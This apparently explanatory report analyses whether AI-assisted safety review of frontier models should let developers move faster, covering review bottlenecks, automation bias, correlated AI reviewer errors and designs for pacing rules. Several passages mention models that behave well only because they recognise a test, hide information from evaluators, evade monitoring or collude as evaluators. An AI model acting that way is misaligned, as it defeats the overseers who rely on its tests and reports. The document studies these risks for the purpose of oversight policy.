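Gathering evidence is only partly automatic. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so someone has to do the task. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Twenty specialists working full-time would need at least four weeks, no matter how fast the AI being tested was.

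Judgment means deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether the evidence is good enough to tell. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 capability update, included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the gap is narrowing. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

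Consultation and appeal depend on people outside the agency. AI can summarise thousands of comments overnight, but a university laboratory or a residents' group may still need weeks to study a proposal and agree on a reply. Automated writing can also add to the agency's work. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 internet rules were fake.

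Enforcement can be quick if the developer cooperates, because the developer can cut off access to an online model within minutes. It takes longer if the developer goes to court, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

AI monitors can notice harm earlier, but they don't shorten the time a slow harm takes to develop. OpenAI's tests missed some failures of a long-running model. The company explained that such a model's persistence gives it more chances to take unwanted actions, and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do.

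### Why ten times faster is only 2.2 times faster

Suppose a review takes 100 days, 60 of them for analysis. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, it takes 6 days, and everything else still takes 40. The whole review then takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant analysis would leave 40 days, making the review only 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same point about computer processors in 1967.

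Now suppose that reviews limit the pace of releases, so releases also come 2.2 times as often, and that a flaw takes 90 days to cause visible harm. In that time, the developer releases an average of 2.0 further models, up from 0.9 on the old schedule. These successors may share the flaw, because developers reuse data and training methods, and the developer built them without knowing about it. If they do, the developer has about three models to fix or withdraw instead of two.

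In this example, the review catches the same share of flaws as before, but the developer releases more models before it can learn from the first. The difference is negligible for a flaw that shows up within a week (0.15 further releases instead of 0.07), but when a flaw takes a year to show up, the developer has released about eight successors by then instead of four.

### A panel that falls behind

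Faster analysis also sends more cases to the people who have to decide them. Suppose a human panel can decide one case a day on average, and receives 0.7 a day. In the standard model of a single queue, where cases arrive at random and vary in length, the mean time from arrival to decision is

1 ÷ (cases the panel can decide per day − cases arriving per day)

which is 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3 days. If AI-assisted analysis produces 40% more cases, the panel receives 0.98 a day, and the mean time rises to 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 days. At one case a day or more, the backlog would grow without limit.

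The delay grows much faster than the caseload because the panel cannot use its idle time to decide cases that have not yet arrived. When several cases arrive at once, a panel that is busy 98% of the time has almost no spare capacity to catch up.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions. If every case took exactly one day to decide, the averages would be 2.2 and 25.5 days. A queue that started empty would also take years to reach the 50-day average, and a real panel would act before then. It could ask for more members or spend less time on each case, which is cheaper. To bring the average back to 3.3 days with 0.98 cases arriving a day, it would have to be able to decide 1.28 a day, which means spending 22% less time on each. Review time could shrink this much gradually, without the panel choosing to lower its standards.

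### Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

A panel short of time may start to rely on an AI's recommendations, and experiments in medicine suggest that people often fail to notice when such advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

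| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers chose how often the suggestions would be wrong, so the results don't show how much harm a real tool would do. A tool that made one mistake in a hundred would mislead people far less often.

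*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were on their own. Junior and non-specialist staff were more likely to agree with wrong advice, as were people who found the advice hard to check.

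Effort matters outside medicine too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI favourably. This is relevant to reviewers of frontier models, because checking an AI's conclusion about a large set of test results might take days.

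Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the system did not flag. Omission is probably the bigger danger in safety review. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of dangerous flaws and a human reviewer misses 20%. If their errors are independent, only 2% of flaws get past both. But if the human sees the AI's clean report first, relaxes, and catches only a quarter of the flaws the AI missed, 7.5% get through. The pair still does better than either alone, but almost four times as many flaws get through as a regulator who assumed independent errors would expect.

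Some working methods reduce this problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software for security flaws, summarises evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they must make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations help if they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task from scratch. Otherwise, they can make people trust wrong answers more.

People can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites newer, more favorable evidence from a 2026 trial, in which AI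 assistance improved doctors' diagnoses, and from reviews of many studies, which found the same on average but with a substantial risk of bias. But in the 2026 trial, doctors working with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. A human signature on an AI-assisted review is therefore weak evidence that a person has caught what the AI missed.

### Notice, reasons, participation and appeal

A decision can be correct and still lack legitimacy if the people it affects had no fair chance to influence or contest it. Notice gives them time to respond before the decision is made. Reasons show which facts and rules the decision rests on, so that a court can check them. Participation brings in information that officials don't have, and gives people who will bear a risk some say in whether to take it. An appeal allows someone other than the original decision-maker to correct the decision.

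AI can write reasons for a decision in seconds, but they have to be the reasons the decision was actually based on. If an official approves a model because a tool gave it a low risk score, a fluent explanation written afterwards won't help a court check whether the score was right.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates one stage of a process and later stages don't keep up. From 2016 the government used software to compare welfare payments with tax records, and largely stopped having staff check the discrepancies. Letters to recipients rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The software spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, so somebody with irregular work could appear to have claimed too much, and had to prove otherwise. The government conceded in 2019 that this method was unlawful. By then it had claimed about A$1.7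 billion from more than 400,000 people. Robodebt used simple automation rather than AI, but AI could produce official decisions even faster.

Faster AI review affects developers and the public differently. A developer whose model the government blocks will know about the decision and can pay lawyers to appeal. Members of the public who would bear the risk of an approval may not hear of it until the model is released, and may never see the evidence. When a regulator shortens the whole process, these members of the public are most likely to lose their chance to respond.

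Studies of whether people accept automated official decisions have had mixed results. Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about ways of making European Union policy. Respondents tended to see an AI system deciding alone as illegitimate. They rated politicians working with AI about as well as politicians alone on process and results, but thought politicians alone, the existing arrangement, gave citizens more of a say. Araujo and colleagues (2020) found more acceptance among 958 people in the Netherlands, who often rated specific decisions by AI at least as highly as those of human experts, despite general worries about automation.

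Whether people accept a decision also depends on the procedure. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that Americans thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but that a hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap. In experiments by Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) on a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud, explaining an automated decision increased trust more than giving people access to the algorithm, though the effects differed between the two cases. In a study of companies' automated decisions, Martin and Waldman found that giving notice did little to make the decisions seem legitimate, while a right of appeal made people more willing to accept bad outcomes.

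Participants in these studies reacted to imagined decisions, none of which was about approving a dangerous AI model. The studies also measured whether people accept a decision, not whether they should, and a persuasive explanation could lead people to trust a bad decision.

### Could AI free time for deliberation?

AI could also give people more time to think. The 100-day review shrinks to 46 days only if the regulator uses all 54 days that AI saves to finish sooner. If it spent 20 of them on judgment and consultation, the review would take 66 days, still about a third less than before. AI could also help the panel directly by improving its briefings. If that cut the average case from a day to 0.8 of a day, the panel could decide 1.25 cases a day. With 0.98 cases arriving each day, the mean time from arrival to decision would fall from 50 days to 3.7.

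For this to work, the saved time has to stay in the schedule, as it did at the FDA, whose deadlines for ordinary drugs did not change when its reviewers got an AI assistant. The caseload also has to stay well below the new capacity. At 1.23 cases a day, the panel with better briefings would be back to a mean of 50 days. The panel's members also need to see the underlying evidence, form a view before reading the AI's, and be able to say no or ask for more time without penalty.

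There is little evidence so far that AI frees much of a decision-maker's time. In the 2024 trial, physicians with a language model averaged 519 seconds per case, and those without one averaged 565. This 8% saving could have been due to chance. Reading and checking the AI's advice also takes time, and the careful methods that reduce over-reliance take more.

### Why the miss rate is hard to know

Faster review finds more flaws per day, but it doesn't show how many remain. A regulator that wants a safety margin needs to know the share of flaws that review misses, and nobody has a list of the flaws that everyone missed. If the regulator's estimate is too low, its rule will allow development to move too fast.

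Testers can estimate the miss rate by planting known flaws and counting how many the reviewers find. For testers to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, reviewers would have to find about 300 planted flaws in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, and testers can plant only the kinds of flaws they think of.

Another way to estimate how many flaws remain is to compare what two reviewers find. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some, then count the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and each reviewer finds 90. If the reviewers' errors are independent, they will find 81 of the same flaws. The usual estimate of the total is 90 × 90 ÷ 81, or 100. Together they have found 99, so the estimate correctly implies that one remains.

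Now suppose the two reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, and 85 of their finds overlap. Together they have found 95 flaws. The estimated total is 90 × 90 ÷ 85, or about 95.3, so almost none seem to remain, but five do. The model looks safer than it would if the reviewers missed flaws independently, even though five times as many flaws got past them.

The reviewers' errors in the example have a correlation of 0.44, which seems realistic for AI reviewers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same average correlation among six frontier models that had to pick the better of two answers. Averaging the verdicts of six judges with that correlation provides only about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges would. Using models from several companies did not solve the problem, since the correlation between frontier judges from different companies was still 0.42.

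Older models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of that correlation may come from events that surprised everybody, but such events affect human forecasters' errors too.

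The overlap may grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models using a measure that allows for chance agreement. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. The basic version of the measure is

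(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

so two such models that agreed 91% of the time would score 0.5. The full version also takes account of which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes.

They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a model from Meta's Llama family, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges showed this pattern after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. If this also happens in safety review, an AI reviewer may be most lenient towards models that share its blind spots.

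Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and finding dangerous flaws in AI agents could be quite different. Neither their study nor *Agreement Overstates Evidence* establishes why the errors overlap. The research also suggests that mixing different kinds of reviewers would partly help, because the correlation between frontier judges' errors and those of the less capable open-weight judges was only 0.07. If a frontier reviewer misses 10% of flaws, adding a second one like it, with a correlation of 0.44, would reduce the share missed to 5%. Adding a weaker reviewer that misses 25%, with a correlation of 0.07, would reduce it to about 3.4%.

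#### Tests are running out

A miss rate measured this year may not apply to next year's models, and it is becoming harder to tell how different those models are. METR measures capability by *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by about 1.8 times in 90 days, which is how long the flaw in the earlier example took to cause visible harm.

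The measurements have become less precise as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which could already do most of METR's older tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a rule had set a threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above or below it.

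METR's new tasks are harder, but the human completion times are mostly estimates, and only a few of the tasks test judgment, as Faisal points out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The time horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could put them off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Regulators can therefore be fairly confident that capabilities are growing quickly, but less confident about how capable a particular model is.

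Tests can also be a poor guide to how models perform in use. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on work that its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. According to Faisal, the writer Ramez Naam estimated from company data that time horizons on real work at an 80% success rate were 33 to 41 times shorter than METR's chart suggests. This would make the models less capable than they seem. But a safety test can understate risk if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

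Pachocki expects that problem to grow and today's methods of checking alignment to get worse. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, he therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models, and experts to attack the safety cases for those models, by the time anyone first uses them. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Stein-Perlman is more pessimistic about any rule that halts development until the evidence looks good enough. He argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that this is unlikely to change soon.

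## Could a pacing rule keep part of the safety gain?

A pacing rule can keep part of a safety gain by letting developers use only some of it to move faster. How much they can safely use depends on how far assessors may have overestimated the gain. A simple risk ceiling lets developers use all of it, so a developer can comply fully and still expose the public to more risk than before.

### How a risk ceiling uses up a gain

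The mechanism needs only three quantities:

Monthly risk = pace × dangerous flaws per unit of progress × miss rate

One unit of progress is what a developer achieves in a month at its current pace. Suppose each unit brings 0.1 dangerous flaws on average, review misses 10% of them, and every missed flaw leads to a disaster. Monthly risk is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the rule caps monthly risk at 1%, the developer is already moving at the fastest pace allowed.

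AI-assisted review then seems to cut the miss rate to 5%. At the old pace, assessed risk would fall to 0.5% a month. The rule allows any pace that keeps assessed risk at or below 1%, so the developer may double its pace, which brings assessed risk back to the ceiling. If the assessors are right, the offset share is 100%, even though nobody has become careless or broken a rule.

Now suppose the true miss rate is 8%. Review has improved, but by less than the assessors think. Monthly risk would have been 0.8% at the old pace, but doubling the pace raises it to 1.6%, or 1.6 times the ceiling. The improvement in review removed 0.2 percentage points of risk and the extra speed added 0.8, so the offset share is 400%.

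Assessors can also err in the other direction, but the errors don't cancel out. Suppose the true miss rate is 6%, and assessors are equally likely to put it at 4% or 8%. If they say 4%, the developer may go 2.5 times as fast as before, and monthly risk is 1.5 times the ceiling. If they say 8%, monthly risk is 0.75 times the ceiling. The average is about 1.13, so even unbiased assessors let through more risk than the rule allows. Developers will also complain about an estimate that is too high and have no reason to complain about one that is too low.

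### Is the total risk any higher?

A defender of the ceiling can reply that we should count the total risk of reaching a given level of capability, not the risk per month. A developer moving twice as fast gets there in half the time, and so runs the higher monthly risk for half as long. Suppose the level that matters is 24 units away. Under the old review, a risk of 1% a month for 24 months adds up to a 21% chance of disaster. With the true miss rate at 8%, the chance is about 17.5% whether the developer takes 24 months at 0.8% a month or 12 months at 1.6%. The expected number of missed flaws is 80% of the original at either speed, because the developer passes through the same 24 units. On this view the offset share is 0%, and the public gets the benefits of the technology a year early.

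The reply is correct if development has a fixed end point and harm depends only on how much progress developers make, not on how much time people have to adapt.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes two kinds of danger, which helps to test the second condition. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capabilities advance, however long that takes. *State hazard* comes from having a dangerous model in use, and it builds up month by month. If all the danger is step hazard and safety research achieves nothing, speed makes no difference to the total. Moving faster reduces state hazard, because the developer spends less time at each dangerous level. In the paper's scenario, if safety research is useless, holding capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage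 points.

But safety research takes time, and what researchers learn can protect every later model. In the same scenario, a month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Applying that rate to the 24-unit example changes the answer:

| Review and pace | Chance of disaster over 24 units |
|---|---|
| Old review (10% missed), old pace | 9.6% |
| New review (8% missed), old pace | 7.8% |
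| New review (8% missed), double pace | 11.3% |

Here the faster developer ends up with more total risk than it had before the review improved, because it reaches the later models with one less year of safety research. The 8.3% is an illustrative figure fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured the real one. The reply is stronger if the real figure is closer to zero.

Legislatures also need time to pass laws, and companies need time to repair software that AI can attack. Some flaws cause visible harm only months after a release. Engineers may also introduce more flaws per unit of progress if they hurry.

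The fixed end point is doubtful too, because developers have not said they will stop at some level, and a ceiling doesn't require them to. If they keep going, the two paces should be compared over the same period. After 24 months at 1.6% a month, ignoring any protection from safety research, the chance of disaster is 32%, compared with 17.5% at the old pace.

A regulator concerned with total risk could limit it directly by giving each developer a budget for all the risk it may create. A monthly ceiling limits the total only loosely. In *Risk Ceilings*, a ceiling of about 4.9% a month for all companies together would permit a total risk of up to 77% over the 30 months allowed, although the paper's best policies stay far below that. Under a budget, a developer that went faster would use up its allowance sooner but would not get a larger one. It could still exceed the intended risk if its oversight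 were overrated. With an assessed miss rate of 5% and a true rate of 8%, it would advance twice as far on the same budget and create 1.6 times the intended risk.

### Passing on only part of the gain

A simple ceiling has a pass-through of 100%, because it turns the whole measured gain into permitted speed. A regulator could set it lower:

Permitted pace = 1 + pass-through × (old miss rate ÷ newly assessed miss rate − 1)

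When the assessed rate halves, the term in brackets equals 1, so a pass-through of 50% allows a pace of 1.5. The table shows the results for the running example, with monthly risk as a multiple of the ceiling.

| Pass-through | Permitted pace | Months to cover 24 units | Monthly risk if true miss rate is 5% | Monthly risk if true miss rate is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
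| 25% | 1.25 | 19.2 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 2 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

With a 50% speed-up, half the safety gain survives if the assessment is right. If the true rate is 8%, monthly risk exceeds the ceiling by a fifth, and even a 25% speed-up would cancel the real improvement. This break-even speed-up is 67% if the true rate is 6%, and 11% if it is 9%. If review hasn't improved at all, any speed-up puts risk above the ceiling.

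The regulator doesn't know the true miss rate, but it can calculate how uncertain its estimate is. Suppose testers plant 100 known flaws and reviewers miss five. The estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so review may still be as poor as before. If reviewers miss 50 out of 1,000, the interval is about 3.7% to 6.5%. A cautious regulator could base the permitted pace on the upper end of the interval. It would then allow no extra speed after the first test and a pace of about 1.5 after the second.

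This rewards developers for better evidence as well as better results. The interval accounts only for sampling error, though, so the regulator would need an extra margin for flaws unlike the planted ones.

Keeping a margin also takes discipline. A developer at 0.75 of the ceiling appears to have room to spare, and it may ask to use that room the next year. If the regulator agrees, the pass-through eventually reaches 100%.

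### Waiting before the pace rises

Suppose the regulator accepts the new 5% estimate but makes the developer keep to the old pace for six months. If nobody learns anything in that time, the wait only postpones the jump in monthly risk to 1.6 times the ceiling. If assessors learn of flaws and correct their estimate to 8%, the developer may go only 1.25 times as fast as before, and monthly risk stays at the ceiling. If the 5% was right, the developer reaches any later level three months later than it could have, because it spends six months covering six units that it could have covered in three.

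*Technology Speed Limits* distinguishes learning by doing, which requires building or deploying more of a technology, from learning by waiting. Waiting is most useful for finding side effects that appear only with time, however much testing a developer does at the start. It is less useful for finding flaws that appear only in stronger models, since nobody has built those models yet.

A wait can also lose its effect after it ends. In *Risk Ceilings*, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late needs only one eighth of its computing power to follow its original research path, instead of half. It can use the rest to catch up unless a limit on pace continues after the wait.

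If computing power is held constant, an extra month of waiting at the start of the paper's 18-month scenario lowers total risk, but an extra month after about month 16 raises it. By then, the current model is itself dangerous to keep running, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

### Independent checks and automatic reversal

Aviation regulators could trust their altimeter figures partly because ground stations measured each aircraft's height without the airline's help. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a similar outside check for AI. An outside agency would run AI evaluators with read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. The evaluators would forecast specific dangerous events over the next one to twelve months, such as a biological attack made possible by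 a particular model.

Disasters are too rare to show whether such forecasts are accurate, so the evaluators would also forecast more frequent events, including release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents. The evaluators would have to match proven human forecasters before regulators relied on them alone. In June 2026 the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and still less accurate than the best human forecasters. Even an evaluator that met this standard might predict release dates well but catastrophes poorly.

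The access is a risk because it would expose a company's secrets to models that its competitors may have built. Abaluck would run the evaluators in sealed environments that release only the probabilities, with the explanations stored securely for regulators. He would also use models from several developers without telling companies which ones. That should make collusion harder, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

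Abaluck's proposal also includes automatic reversal. If forecast risk passes a threshold, development pauses, and it resumes only after the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period. If a risk ceiling worked the same way, developers would have to slow down as soon as risk passed the ceiling, and they could speed up again only after a sustained fall in risk, not after one good test result.

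Slowing down again limits how long a mistake lasts, but it can't undo the effects. If six months pass before anyone discovers that the true miss rate is 8%, the developer has already run a risk of 1.6% a month instead of 0.8%, which adds up to nearly five percentage points of extra risk. Engineers will also still know any better training method they learned before the slowdown.

A company that has to slow down after bad news also has a reason to hide it. Abaluck suggests punishing concealment with heavy fines, loss of permission to train models and, in some cases, criminal charges. He thinks models hiding information from the evaluators could be a bigger problem, and doubts that anyone can prevent it entirely.

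### A ceiling that tightens

Lowering the ceiling as oversight improves can have the same effect as a lower pass-through. If the ceiling falls from 1% to 0.75% when the assessed miss rate halves, the permitted pace is 1.5, the same as with a 50% pass-through. But with the lower ceiling, the margin between 0.75% and 1% no longer looks like unused room to speed up.

If every improvement in oversight lowers the ceiling, however, developers have less reason to improve oversight and may withhold improvements until they need them. A ceiling that falls on fixed dates avoids this. If it halves every year, for example, a developer can keep its pace as long as its assessed miss rate also halves every year, but has to slow down if its oversight improves more slowly.

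The schedule may require more safety progress than researchers can make. In *Risk Ceilings*, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody had done any safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. At the paper's central estimate of how productive safety research is, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if all computing power goes to safety research. Cutting the ceiling in half would add one more halving.

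The paper's ceiling delays development by 12 months at the central estimate of how productive safety research will be, 25 months if research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government under pressure from a foreign rival would probably abandon the ceiling before a delay that long was over.

### Limits that ignore the quality of oversight

A rule can also keep the whole gain by not tying pace to oversight. The AI Futures Project's minimum compute shares (70% for customers, 25% for safety research) and its nine-month minimum model age work this way, because none of them loosens when the miss rate falls. If the pace stays at 1, monthly risk is 0.5 times the ceiling when the assessors are right and 0.8 times the ceiling when the true rate is 8%.

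Economic theory gives some support to firm limits. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) shows that combining a fixed fee for risky research with a hard quota can protect society whatever the developer privately learns. *Technology Speed Limits* reaches a similar result for a cap on how fast a technology grows. A developer with bad news may choose to stay below the cap, but one that would gain more than society from success, or suffer less from failure, can't exceed it. The paper also proves that, among rules with the same worst-case guarantee, this cap is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace later.

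But the cap in that paper changes as the regulator learns, so the result doesn't support a cap that ignores evidence about oversight. The result also assumes that developers can't distort what the regulator knows. If they can, the case for a limit that doesn't depend on the regulator's assessment is stronger than the theorem suggests.

*Risk Ceilings* compares the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares for customers and safety research lower the chance of catastrophe in every version, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a risk ceiling ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and that of a minimum model age from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. Ceilings and age limits cause most of their delay late in development, when dangerous models are already in use. The paper assumes that assessors measure risk perfectly, so the ceiling's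 bad results don't include the further problem of an underestimated miss rate.

Fixed limits give developers no reward for safer models, and they also have to be strict to have much effect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses much the same model and finds that cutting capability research from 50% of computing power to 25% delays the final milestone only from month 18 to month 22. The delay is short because halving the computing power for research cuts its speed by less than half, and the supply of computing power keeps growing.

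If 70% goes to customers and 25% to safety, 5% remains for capability research, but the AI Futures Project assumes that spillovers from safety work would add the equivalent of another 5%. Companies could also pay an outside firm to generate training data and count the work as serving a customer, so the AI Futures Project would ban them from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It would start the share for published safety research at about 5%, which would be acceptable even if companies effectively spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the rules were working. One drawback of publication is that companies may avoid using their best code in research that others will see.

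### Kaplan's warning about pretraining

A limit on one part of development can push work into another part that is harder to oversee. Jared Kaplan raised this problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), a response to Pachocki's proposal for common limits based on *pretraining loss*, the measure of prediction error from which perplexity is calculated. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

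Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

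Kaplan also shares Stein-Perlman's worry that developers could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text containing a Z, because it assigns zero probability to that text, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this change but might miss a subtler one.

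Kaplan's third objection is the most directly relevant to safety. He argues that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also repeats a point from Kaplan's post, that developers could spend the time finding better training methods.

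In the risk formula, this would raise the number of dangerous flaws per unit of progress. Suppose a cap halves the pace, but the remaining progress comes mostly from reinforcement learning and brings 1.5 times as many flaws per unit. Monthly risk then falls by a quarter instead of a half. If it brings twice as many, monthly risk doesn't fall at all. Nobody has published a measurement of this ratio, so Kaplan's warning is a good reason to watch for the shift but doesn't show that a cap would backfire.

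Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would show progress that loss doesn't reflect, although evasion is hard to measure in a model that is good at it.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still think a limit on loss would be better than none. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would have to cover more than pretraining. They also worry that unused advances would accumulate under the limit and allow very fast growth once someone lifted or broke it. They reply that the time gained may outweigh the harm from faster growth later, and that regulators could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict progress in training methods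 as well.

### What would the margin cost?

Amodei's point that people can die because of delay applies to any pass-through below 100%. In the running example, lowering it from 100% to 50% means taking 16 months instead of 12 to cover 24 units. If the extra time brings no safety benefit, the delay doesn't reduce the total chance of disaster. If safety research works as well as *Risk Ceilings* assumes and the true miss rate is 8%, the delay reduces that chance from 11.3% to 9.9%. Whether that reduction justifies the delay depends on how many people the technology would save by arriving four months earlier and how bad the disaster would be.

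Uncertainty about how productive safety research will be also reduces the value customers get from AI services. *Risk Ceilings* considers a regulator that wants to guarantee both the ceiling and a maximum delay of one year, even if safety research is only about 70% as productive as the central estimate. Customers then lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. If the regulator can rule out anything below the central estimate, the five-year loss falls to about 4%. Better evidence can therefore preserve access to services as well as improve safety. These figures exclude deaths from delayed medicines and the value of surviving to use the services.

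#### Rivals at home and abroad

The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up if US development halted, so a four-month delay would use up perhaps a third of that lead. The group adds that racing may not protect the lead, because US companies can't yet stop a foreign government from stealing their models. Slowing capabilities while quickly improving security could leave the US further ahead when superhuman AI arrives. That depends on the security work succeeding and on China not making faster progress by itself.

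A fixed limit uses up a fairly predictable amount of the lead, while a strict ceiling uses up more if safety research goes badly, which is also when speeding up would be most dangerous.

Competition between US companies is a reason to apply the same pass-through to all of them. In Gan's model, three companies race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one company follows that rule, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost.

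The inputs are illustrative, and 69 months is far longer than a one-year lead would allow. If the figure is roughly right, it supports Lifland's view that making the risk very small requires an international agreement. A modest domestic margin would achieve much less.

In September 2026 six leading companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan argues that in this model, the audits alone could reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

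#### Pressure on assessors

Companies would press assessors hardest under a simple ceiling, because a small drop in the estimated miss rate would raise the permitted pace so much. Lowering the estimate from 6% to 5% raises the permitted pace by 20% at full pass-through, but only by 7% at a pass-through of 25%. The gain from each percentage point also grows as oversight improves. At full pass-through, lowering the estimate from 2% to 1% would double the permitted pace, although the two rates would be very hard to tell apart. German banks understated their risks most where the capital formula rewarded it most, and a ceiling would give companies the same incentive. A regulator could weaken that incentive by capping how much the pace may rise in any year, whatever the assessment.

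Fixed limits are easier to defend against pressure because an auditor can more easily check how a company used its chips than whether a risk estimate was honest. The AI Futures Project adds that a limit on computing power would apply to all companies equally, which leaves a government less room to single one out.

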